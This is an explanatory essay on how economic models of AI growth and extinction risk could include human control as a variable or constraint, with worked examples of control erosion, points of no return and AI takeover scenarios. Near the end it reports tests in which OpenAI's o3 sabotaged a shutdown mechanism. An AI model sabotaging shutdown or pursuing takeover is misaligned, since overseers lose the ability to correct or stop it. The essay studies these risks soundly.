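# Human control as a variable or constraint in economic models of AI growth and risk

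## What growth-and-risk models maximize and why human control is absent

Economists use models of AI growth and risk to study how much advanced AI a society should use, given that it may make people far richer and may also kill them all. The models come from growth theory, the part of economics that studies how living standards change over decades. In a typical model, AI raises consumption at some yearly rate and brings some yearly probability of human extinction. An imagined decision-maker then chooses the amount of AI use that maximizes expected welfare.

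Growth-and-risk models leave out human control, meaning people's ability to make the decisions that shape their society or to reverse decisions that machines have made. In these models, a future in which everyone is alive and wealthy but AI systems make all the important decisions scores close to the maximum. Economists can extend the standard model to account for this loss by including control in the measure of welfare, ranking it above consumption, or ruling out policies that let it fall too far. The best amount of AI use depends on which method they choose.

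### The planner, utility and constraints

The imagined decision-maker, whom economists call the planner, knows how the economy works, cares about everyone equally and can carry out whatever plan scores best. No such person exists. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a welfare analysis of AI takeover scenarios, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies would make the real decision. They suspect that these people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The planner's answer is a useful standard for judging actual decisions but a poor forecast of them.

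The planner maximizes utility, a number that represents how good a life is. In growth models, utility usually depends only on consumption, meaning the food, housing, medicine and everything else a person uses in a year. Utility rises more and more slowly as consumption grows, because an extra thousand dollars matters far more to someone who lives on five thousand a year than to a millionaire.

The risk-aversion parameter γ sets how quickly the utility gained from extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the gains add up to a finite sum and utility has an upper limit. The parameter is named for risk aversion because a person with a high γ gets little out of a win, suffers badly from a loss, and turns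 down bets that a person with a low γ would take. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most empirical estimates.

A state variable is a quantity whose current value was fixed by past choices and whose future value depends on present ones. In a savings account, for example, past deposits and withdrawals determine today's balance, and a deposit today changes next month's. A constraint is a limit that the planner has to respect whatever the benefit of crossing it. A driver in a hurry may weigh a toll against the minutes it saves, but if she treats the speed limit as a constraint, she looks for the fastest route she can drive without exceeding it.

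### Jones's simple model

The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduced the trade-off between growth and extinction to a single choice. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), followed a year later. The choice is T, the cumulative deployment of AI, in years of use at full speed. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at the rate g, so that after T years

c = c₀ · exp(gT),

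where c₀ is consumption today. Each year of use also carries an extinction hazard δ, and the probability that humanity survives all T years is exp(−δT).

Jones then collapses time. The planner picks T once, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and the survivors consume c for ever after. With N people and a discount rate ρ (the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future welfare), that endless stream of utility is worth (N/ρ) · u(c) today. Death has a utility of zero. Expected welfare is therefore

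W(T) = exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · exp(gT)).

Suppose the planner lets AI run slightly longer. Differentiating W with respect to T gives

dW/dT = exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · [ g · c · u′(c) − δ · u(c) ],

where u′(c) is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. The first term in the bracket is the gain: consumption rises by g · c units, each worth u′(c). The second is the expected loss, because with probability δ everyone loses the whole of u(c). Running AI longer pays as long as the gain is the larger of the two. At the best stopping point they are equal, and dividing both by δ · u′(c) · c leaves Jones's rule:

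v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g/δ.

N and ρ drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. A patient planner and an impatient one therefore choose the same T, a result specific to the assumption that everything happens at once.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from consuming more. The planner therefore runs AI until v reaches g/δ. If v starts above g/δ, the planner never runs AI.

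Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life in the United States, around 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or 250,000 dollars a year. Consumption per person is about 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and v = 6. He sets present consumption to 1 and adds a constant ū to the utility function to reproduce this figure. For γ = 2, the function is u(c) = ū − 1/c, marginal utility is 1/c², and v(c) = ū · c − 1. Since v(1) must be 6, ū is 7. Utility is therefore 6 at present consumption and approaches a ceiling of 7 as consumption grows without limit.

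For growth under AI Jones takes g = 10%, against the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for the past 150 years. For the hazard he tries 1% and 2%, values he describes as "completely made up". At δ = 1% the ratio g/δ is 10, and the best plans are these:

| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use T | Consumption (today = 1) | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
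| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, v = 6 + log c, so log c must rise by 4 for v to reach 10. Consumption must therefore grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to get there. With γ = 2, the condition is 7c − 1 = 10, so consumption needs to rise only to 11/7, or 1.57 times its present level, and the planner uses AI for four and a half years. At δ = 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner uses no AI at any of the three values of γ.

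The result that a planner facing a 2% hazard would not run AI at all is sensitive to the inputs. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), keeps the figure of 10 million dollars but uses consumption of 56,000 dollars per person, the figure for 2023. If a year of life is still worth 250,000 dollars, v is then about 4.5. With γ = 2, a planner facing a 2% hazard would now run AI for about a year, and one facing a 1% hazard would run it for seven years instead of four and a half. The rule still holds under such revisions, but its numerical answers change a good deal with inputs that nobody knows precisely.

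The results depend even more on what counts as welfare. Jones's second model calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking to get AI when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. With γ = 2 and AI growth of 10%, that risk is 4.9%. If AI delivered infinite consumption at once, it would rise only to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI also halves ordinary mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer lives are, as Jones puts it, in the same units as extinction risk, and the ceiling does not limit their value. Adding one consideration to the objective changes the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does, which is a reason to examine what the objective leaves out.

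### Survival without influence

If AI carries no risk of extinction, then δ = 0 and the ratio g/δ has no finite value, so v can never reach it. The loss term in the derivative also vanishes, leaving g · c · u′(c), which is positive at every level of consumption. The planner therefore always gains from more AI and never stops.

This can happen even when the gains are small. With γ = 2 and g = 10%, utility after T years of AI is 7 − exp(−0.1T), which is 6.63 after ten years and 6.98 after forty. The fortieth year adds only about 0.002, but nothing offsets that gain.

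Suppose that during those forty years every consequential decision passes from people to AI systems, and that people can never take any of them back. The score is still 6.98. The best plan at a 1% hazard, which uses AI for four and a half years, has an expected utility of about 6.08, and using no AI gives 6. A planner with this objective would therefore prefer the outcome in which people are rich but powerless to either of these alternatives.

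Jones neither recommends this nor discusses the case. His introduction mentions the fear that humans "could be left behind or even annihilated", but his equations include only annihilation. He closes by listing considerations he omitted: spending on AI safety, delay until the technology is safer, and whether a 10% chance that everybody dies is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The 2025 paper again equates catastrophe with extinction. Gilson's (2026) account of his views for Stanford's business school does the same, and its two worst cases are an engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

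Growiec and Prettner come much closer to the problem because they model the loss of control explicitly. They define an AI takeover as the point at which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They argue that the largest growth gains require a takeover, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and a central range of 20 to 30% with one. If the AI shares human goals and keeps correcting its understanding of them, the extinction hazard is zero, and they conclude that takeover is "always strictly preferred" to no takeover. Their planner counts no loss from handing over all major decisions, but is extremely cautious about death. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% probability of immediate extinction.

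Growiec and Prettner's list of ways a takeover could go wrong includes loss of agency, along with pollution and the risk of nuclear war, as a side effect that may build up in a fast-growing automated economy. They also name permanent disempowerment as a possible result. But all these side effects enter the mathematics through the extinction hazard, so welfare does not change if people lose their agency and live on in comfort.

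A different objective would not necessarily bring human control into the model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider a welfare function that can count the consumption of AI agents as well as humans, with a parameter λ for how far society accepts the agents as its successors. At λ = 0, the agents' consumption is pure waste. At λ = 1, it is the legitimate consumption of the next generation, and it is acceptable for human consumption to fall to zero if the agents do well enough. They also argue that augmenting people's abilities would help to maintain human agency, but their assessment of a given future depends on whose consumption counts.

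*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario called "relative disempowerment", in which people are rich but powerless. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, but people still live well on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. Output grows fast and technology advances, while AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations for purposes unrelated to humans.

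Culture could go the same way. People might have more art and entertainment than ever, but AI would make most of it and human creators would retreat into niches. People might also have AI companions as colleagues, therapists and partners. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

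They distinguish this from "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment would show up in Jones's model as a fall in consumption. The first outcome would not show up at all, provided that g measures growth in what people themselves consume rather than in total output, much of which would go to the machines.

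Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment might happen because of incentives, such as the pressure on firms to drop human oversight when competitors have done so. They also think that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, in which case δ would not be zero. Setting δ to zero separates the loss of influence from the danger to life.

A reasonable argument for leaving control out is that people may want it mainly because it protects their lives and incomes. If so, δ and g already include its value, and a separate term would count it twice. This argument holds only if a safe and comfortable life without influence lacks nothing important. Kulveit and colleagues reject that premise. They would see an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Economic theory cannot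 settle this disagreement, but a model with a control variable can express both positions, since giving control a weight of zero represents the view that it has no value of its own and recovers Jones's result.

Even on the protective view, Jones's planner decides that AI should run for four and a half years, and AI then stops. The model assumes that somebody can still switch it off, but heavy use of AI might erode that control.

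### Three ways to add control

Adding human control to a growth model requires a way to measure it. Let h be the control share, the fraction of consequential decisions that people effectively make or can reverse, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Outside growth theory, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a comparable scale, rating human agency from 0 to 1, and separates extinction from the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans. In a growth model, h would be a state variable, like the savings balance, and AI use would reduce it.

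The mildest change adds human control, h, to utility alongside consumption. The control weight ω is the utility people lose each year if they have no control (h = 0) instead of full control (h = 1), and they lose proportionately less if they give up only part of it. The planner then gives up some control whenever the extra consumption is worth more than the control lost.

A planner who gives control lexicographic priority over consumption compares two futures by their control and considers consumption only if they tie, so no gain in consumption can make up for a loss of control. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A softer version applies the priority only until control reaches a floor, h_min.

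A hard constraint also uses such a floor but leaves the planner's goals unchanged. The planner maximizes consumption utility and survival as in Jones's model, but may not choose any plan in which h drops below h_min. Above the floor, control has no effect on the score.

No published growth model appears to compare the three versions, so the worked example here extends Jones's simple model beyond anything he claims for it. The example keeps his growth rate of g = 10% for when AI runs at full speed, and it sets γ = 2, as in the middle row of the table above. Consumption, c, is 1 today and gives utility of 7 − 1/c, so utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. AI-driven growth can therefore add at most one unit of utility a year in any of the three versions.

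## What the human control variable measures

All three approaches depend on the control share h, so h needs an exact definition. People could disagree about what counts as human control even in ordinary cases. Suppose a minister signs every order an AI system drafts. One observer might say she governs because no order takes effect without her signature, while another might say the AI governs because it writes the orders and she never changes them.

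### The control share

The definition starts from all the consequential decisions in a society in one year. A decision is consequential if choosing differently would lead to a noticeably different outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and achieve them reliably, and it excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising.

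Each decision i then gets three numbers. The weight wᵢ measures how much depends on the decision. The number mᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far people effectively made it. The number rᵢ, also between 0 and 1, measures how far people could still reverse it, which requires that they would notice a mistake and have the authority, skill and time to undo it. The control share is

h = Σ wᵢ · max(mᵢ, rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

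Taking the larger of mᵢ and rᵢ means a decision counts in full if people made it or can undo it, and never counts twice.

For example, a planning ministry might make 1,000 decisions a year. AI grants or refuses 990 building permits, each with a weight of 1, and officials decide ten zoning plans, each with a weight of 99. The officials make 1% of the decisions, but 50% by weight. If they could also notice and reverse mistakes in half of the permit decisions, h would be 0.75.

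The weights are a matter of judgment, and the result depends heavily on them. The officials' weighted share before any reversals is 8% if a zoning plan weighs 9 times as much as a permit, and 91% if it weighs 999 times as much. No market prices the importance of a decision, so an estimate of h should include the range that reasonable weights produce.

People and AI can also share a single decision. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), an organization's final choice is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a separately validated process, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the AI's. If the AI recommends a loan of 100,000 dollars, the validated process recommends 60,000 and α is 0.75, the bank lends 90,000. For this loan, mᵢ would be 0.25 if people run the validated process.

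The remainder, 1 − h, is the share of decisions outside human control. It can be larger than the share that AI controls because, as Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, fake evidence is now easy to generate and hard to check. Courts that receive too much of it could lose control of their verdicts even though no AI decides the cases.

### Five possible counts

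A modeler could replace h with something simpler. Economic statistics already cover the tasks that people do and the income that their labor earns. Counting the decisions that people make requires a list of decisions, and weighting them requires a view of their consequences. Counting the decisions that people could still reverse is harder again, because it depends on what would happen if they tried. Four cases pull the five counts apart:

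| What the modeler counts | Minister who signs every AI draft | Pilot who can override the autopilot but has lost the skill | Owner who sets goals and delegates everything else | Ruler who alone controls a country's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people do | Few | Few | Almost none | Almost none |
| Labor income people earn | All | All | None | None |
| Decisions people make | All on paper, none in effect | Few | Almost none | Almost none |
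| Decisions weighted by consequences | All on paper, none in effect | Mainly emergencies | Most | Most |
| Decisions people could reverse | All on paper | All on paper | All, if the owner can see the results | All, but only the ruler can do it |

Tasks and income describe work, and people can do a lot of work without any say in its purpose. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that can employ both people and AI agents. In one example, set before AI arrives, each coder, writer and coordinator earns a wage equal to what they add to the economy's total surplus. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing and earn 2.41 each, compared with 4.15 for the specialists. Their wage would be the same whether they chose the firm's products or only passed on messages, as long as they added the same amount to the surplus.

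### Human economic power as a share of labor income

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, builds a measure of human economic power from labor income alone:

P_h = w_h · L_h / (w_h · L_h + w_A · L_A).

Here w_h and L_h are the wage and quantity of human labor, and w_A and L_A are those of AI labor. Total labor is 1, so L_h = 1 − L_A. As AI does more of the labor, human wages fall according to w_h = w₀ · exp(−λ · L_A), while AI wages rise towards a limit w_∞ according to w_A = w_∞ · (1 − exp(−λ · L_A)). The constant λ sets how quickly both wages change.

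If AI does no labor, P_h is 1. If AI does all of it, L_h is 0 and so is P_h. (Stiefenhofer's own expression for this endpoint omits the factor L_h and reduces to exp(−λ), which is close to zero only when λ is large.)

When P_h is zero, people earn nothing by working, but they may still govern. Stiefenhofer concludes that power passes to the owners of AI, who are people. One remedy he proposes is public ownership. In a country that adopted it, P_h could be zero and citizens, like today's pensioners, could still vote without earning wages. Their elected parliament could decide what the machines produce, who receives the proceeds and which machines to switch off.

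P_h can also stay high while people lose their influence. Stiefenhofer expects w_∞ to approach zero, because AI can work at almost no cost. If λ = 3, w₀ = 1 and AI does nine-tenths of the labor, the human wage falls to 7% of its original level. P_h is then 0.8% if w_∞ = 1, but 89% if w_∞ = 0.001. People work and earn the same amount in both cases, but cheaper AI labor makes the denominator smaller. P_h would also be high in a country where people held well-paid jobs carrying out instructions from AI systems.

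### Approval without influence

The minister's case depends on what it means to make a decision effectively. Organization theorists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the power to affect what happens. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to firms that use AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a practical test for approvals. The person approving must be able to see the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. A minister who receives forty orders at five o'clock with no supporting papers fails this test. Even with the papers, she may have little influence if the AI selects which options she sees.

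Chin and colleagues describe a recent failure of this kind. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. Many Koreans took it as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. The campaign went through four stages of approval involving seven people. Some of them reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Formally, people made this decision (mᵢ = 1), but they had almost no effective part in it.

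mᵢ also depends on the rules around a recommendation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces in which an AI recommends who should do which work. In one, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation takes effect by default, and employees have to justify any exception. The AI's output is the same in both, but mᵢ is lower in the second.

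*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's influence by using information theory to estimate how much of an outcome only the human accounts for. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to weapons that detect, classify and attack targets with some human involvement. They found that the human's share was often low, even when the human performed major functions, and concluded that a general policy of keeping humans "in the loop" is misleading.

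A record of past decisions can also understate influence. If an AI drafts only excellent orders, a minister who reads each one carefully and agrees leaves the same record as one who signs blindly. They behave differently only when a bad draft arrives. An auditor could estimate mᵢ by planting a few bad drafts and seeing how many the minister catches.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving people's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word.

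*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the loss to one such person. The loss is what she could have attained on her own minus what she can expect to attain with the AI's advice, both judged by her original goals. Because good advice reduces the measured loss, someone who always obeys a benevolent adviser may show no loss, even though mᵢ is near zero. The index also excludes the possibility that the advice changes what she wants. The control share has the same gap, because it records whether people decide but not what has shaped their wishes.

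### An override that nobody can use

The pilot's case concerns reversal. She can disconnect the autopilot at any moment, so in principle she can correct everything it does. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* reports a test of pilots who had trained to fly manually and then spent most of their careers flying with high automation. Their manual control had declined somewhat but was largely intact. They did much worse at tracking the aircraft's position, planning the next steps and recognizing instrument failures. For routine corrections rᵢ would still be high, but in an emergency, where the weight is greatest, it could be low.

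In 2009, for example, the automatic system on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings and soon handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

Practice can preserve the skill. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, the aviation industry has learned that skill decay from automation is predictable and can be reversed only with active effort. Pilots therefore fly manually on some routine flights, and the article suggests that doctors should do a minimum amount of work without AI.

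Maintaining the ability to reverse decisions therefore has an ongoing cost, and people may maintain too little of it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population for which independence from AI is costly but protects against AI failure. The degree of independence that maximizes growth is the probability of failure divided by the cost of independence, up to a maximum of one. If the probability is 10% and the cost is 0.3, people stay one-third independent. That may be too little to keep AI under control, and people can reach that level without deciding to give up control.

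### Delegation and the scales of control

An owner who delegates everything except the goals may still have a great deal of control. Chin and colleagues compare delegation to herding, in which a shepherd controls the flock through a dog without commanding each sheep. They set four conditions for control. An entity must be able to set and change its goals, have a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Its subordinates or systems must also pursue goals that fit its own.

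The owner meets these conditions if she can change the goals next month, find out from independent sources whether the AI is achieving them, and replace it if it is not. She does not meet them if everything she knows about the business comes from the AI, or if she takes the goals themselves from an AI-generated strategic plan, a practice Chin and colleagues see growing among companies.

They treat control as a matter of degree and argue that any claim about it must specify who has control and at what level. For example, a person who misses a train has lost control of her journey but not of her life. They examine three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central authority, and its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and their institutions.

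Control can rise at one scale while it falls at another. A government that uses AI to restrict free speech gains control, while its citizens become less able to hold it to account. Control can also fall for many groups at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought in late 2025, so a fault at one supplier could disrupt many firms at the same time.

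### The present level and permanent loss

The control share measures current control, and a low value may be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate quantities for the current level of control and the risk of losing it permanently. H_agency(t) is people's effective influence at time t, on the scale from 0 to 1. Q_agency is the probability that people avoid permanently losing that influence, given that a specified hazardous AI process is under way. This includes cases where they lose it temporarily and then recover it.

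A country that hands most public decisions to AI during a war might have an H_agency of 0.3 and a Q_agency of 0.95, if the law ends the arrangement after a year and trained officials are ready to return. A second country might have an H_agency of 0.9 and a Q_agency of only 0.5, because people still make most decisions but are closing the institutions through which they could take back the rest. The second country would rank far ahead if the two were compared only on current H_agency.

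A low Q_agency is a forecast, and a long period of low H_agency may still end, so neither is proof that a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires a separate explanation of why the loss can't realistically be reversed.

In a growth model, h corresponds to H_agency, while Q_agency depends on how h changes over time and whether people can regain lost control. The reversibility term rᵢ is narrower than Q_agency because it covers only whether people could overturn one refused loan, not whether they could ever regain the power to write the lending rules.

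### One number for many people

If h counts decisions made by people, it is close to 1 in a country where one ruler alone controls the AI, because he can make or reverse every important decision. That country gets the same score as a democracy, even though everyone else in it may have no control at all.

To tell them apart, the model needs a score for each person. The score could measure how far she can make or reverse the decisions that affect her, alone or through elections, courts and other institutions. Everyone can have a high score at once, because people share these institutions. The model might also need separate scores for different areas of life. Chin and colleagues suggest seven domains where control may matter most to humanity: technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals.

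The modeler then has to combine the scores. Suppose a society has two people, Ana and Ben, and two domains, politics and markets. The "lower person" column shows the smaller of the two people's averages across domains. The "lower domain" column shows the smaller of the two domains' averages across people.

| Society | Ana (politics, markets) | Ben (politics, markets) | Overall average | Lower person | Lower domain |
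|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One ruler | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Markets lost to AI | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divided | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same in all four societies. The minimum across people shows the presence of a ruler, and the minimum across domains shows the loss of control over markets. In the divided society, all three summaries are 0.5 even though Ana has no say over markets and Ben has none over politics. Only the lowest single entry in the table would show this.

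A minimum is less useful in a large population because someone, such as an infant or a patient in a coma, always has almost no control, which keeps the minimum near zero whatever happens to everyone else.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula that lies between the average and the minimum. They measure each person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably attain any one of k different goals has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two goals is worth one bit and having no choice is worth zero. Options add power only if the person can use them, and a menu too long for her to handle lowers her score. If xᵢ is the power of person i, then

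combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · xᵢ),

where ξ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. A powerful person's term in the sum is already close to zero, so giving that person still more power hardly changes the total.

This limits how far one person's gain can compensate for another's loss. Suppose that k + 1 people have one bit each, so that the sum is (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ). If one of them loses her last choice, her term becomes 1, so the sum cannot be less than 1 however powerful the other k become. Their gains therefore cannot make up for her loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 3, at least eight people would have to gain power to outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. Protecting everyone in a country of ten million in this way would take a ξ of at least 23.3. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme but defend it by appeal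 to minimal individual rights.

The worked example uses a single h, which starts at 1, and assumes that AI use removes the same proportion of control from every person in every domain. If each person's score is measured relative to her present level, the average and the minima are then always equal, and h can represent any of them. Starting at 1 also makes today's unequal distribution of control the baseline, so h = 0.8 means people have lost a fifth of whatever control they had. Actual deployment would probably affect some people and domains first, and a floor under the average would then allow losses that a floor under either minimum would forbid.

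## How control changes as AI is deployed

A planner who cares about control needs to know how using AI today affects the control share tomorrow. The worked example describes this with one equation of motion:

dh/dt = −φ·a·h + r·(1 − h).

The left side is the yearly change in h. The right side subtracts the control people lose by using AI and adds the control they take back.

### Loss and recovery

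The erosion rate φ is the proportion of their remaining control that people lose in a year of AI use at full speed, 5% in the example. The loss is proportional to the deployment speed a, so people lose 2.5% a year at half speed and nothing with AI switched off. They also lose fewer percentage points as their control shrinks, about five in a full-speed year when h is 1 and about two and a half when h is 0.5.

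The recovery rate r is the share of lost control, 1 − h, that people regain each year. If r is 2%, a society at h = 0.5 regains one percentage point of control a year, for instance by retraining officials or returning decisions to elected bodies.

Without recovery, and with AI at full speed, h falls by the same proportion every year. After T years,

h(T) = exp(−φT).

At φ = 5%, people keep 95% of their control after one year, 61% after ten and 37% after twenty. They lose half of it in about 14 years. Jones's planner with γ = 2, who runs AI for four and a half years at a 1% hazard, would leave people with 80% of their control. The planner with log utility, who runs it for forty years, would leave them with 14%. Nobody has measured φ, and the results depend a good deal on its value. After four and a half years, people would keep 96% of their control at φ = 1% and 64% at φ = 10%.

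Recovery slows the fall in h and eventually stops it. With r = 2% and AI at full speed, h settles at r/(φ + r), or 29%, where people regain as much control each year as they lose. If AI stops, h climbs back towards 1, but a society that loses a fifth of its control in four and a half years needs about 35 years to regain half of what it lost.

### A point of no return

The recovery rate r may not stay constant, because people need some control to regain more. For example, they need officials who still understand the work and courts that can enforce an order to switch a system off. A simple way to model this is to set r to zero when control falls below a threshold.

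Suppose the threshold is h = 0.5 and r is 2% when h is above it. At full speed, h reaches the threshold after about 17 years. If a country stops using AI just before then, h recovers to about 0.75 over the next 35 years. If it stops one year later, h is about 0.48 and stays there permanently.

When nobody knows where the threshold lies, delaying further AI use is worthwhile if research in the meantime has a good enough chance of locating it. With γ = 2, a society that has already used AI for four and a half years would raise its utility from 6.36 to 6.42 by using it for one more. Postponing that extra year by a year would give up the 0.06 gain once. If the extra year of use crossed the threshold, people would bear the loss of control every year from then on. If nobody learns anything during the delay, society faces the same gamble later.

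The AI takeover in Growiec and Prettner's analysis is an extreme version of this threshold, in which h falls to nearly zero and r is zero from then on. They expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones, and because an AI pursuing almost any open-ended goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Some laboratory evidence supports the second reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on mathematics problems. The number fell to 7 when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. These results suggest that people cannot assume they will be able to switch an AI off. They are not evidence that the model wished to survive, because the researchers who ran the tests attributed the sabotage mainly to training that rewards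 finishing tasks.

Even a working off switch might not help. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI stops working after replacing human-built machines with equipment that people cannot operate. Humanity then has to rebuild its technology by itself, possibly amid violent conflict.

### Waiting to learn about irreversible damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is the closest economic precedent for a model with irreversible losses. In its model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector that has adopted it faces some probability of being unable to switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to withdraw language models even after finding that students learn less with them.

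Society doesn't know in advance whether a disaster will come. Each year without one is mildly good news, and the planner lowers the estimated risk. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman calibrate, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > p · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. On the right, p is the yearly probability that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot go back, and the bracket is what the sector would then lose over all future years.

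Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, so p starts at 0.5% a year. If no disaster occurs, the chance that one ever will falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

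Faster growth delays full adoption because damage grows along with the technology. Dividing by ρ − g_N turns a permanent, growing loss into its present value, which is 71 times the first year's loss at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. By the condition above, the first sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, against 18 for the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But adoption in the most dangerous sectors comes much later than with the slower one. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

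These timetables do not apply to the worked example. The model requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, so if growth were 10%, the planner would have to discount the future at more than 10% a year. The planner is also risk-neutral, and the damage is lost goods rather than lost control.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt a technology. This assumption matters more for control than for misuse. A few early cases might well be enough to reveal misuse, but society might detect a threshold in human control only when approaching it. In that case, a planner who waits with AI switched off would learn nothing, and small, reversible trials would be better than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility for future work.

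Their results on private firms apply more directly. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, and so would a firm that saves money by removing human oversight while the rest of society bears most of the loss of control. The planner's best speed is therefore likely to be slower than the market's.

### What sets the two rates

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people's ability to spot AI's mistakes depends on a stock of experience, S, which grows with practice and fades at a yearly rate d:

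dS/dt = practice − d·S.

Practice includes routine work and simulations. The cost of checking a task equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the result becomes clear, divided by her experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Firms check only the tasks whose checking cost fits their budget.

If AI takes over routine work and people practice a sixth as much as before, their experience eventually falls to a sixth as well. Checking then costs six times as much at the same wage. Firms first stop checking the tasks with the slowest feedback, which include many of the decisions with the largest consequences. Simulated practice can fill the gap, but someone has to pay for it because trainees no longer learn while doing useful work.

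The same paper contains an equation with exactly the form of the equation of motion for h. Its variable is the alignment of AI systems with human intentions, τ:

dτ/dt = −η·Δm·τ + E·(1 − τ).

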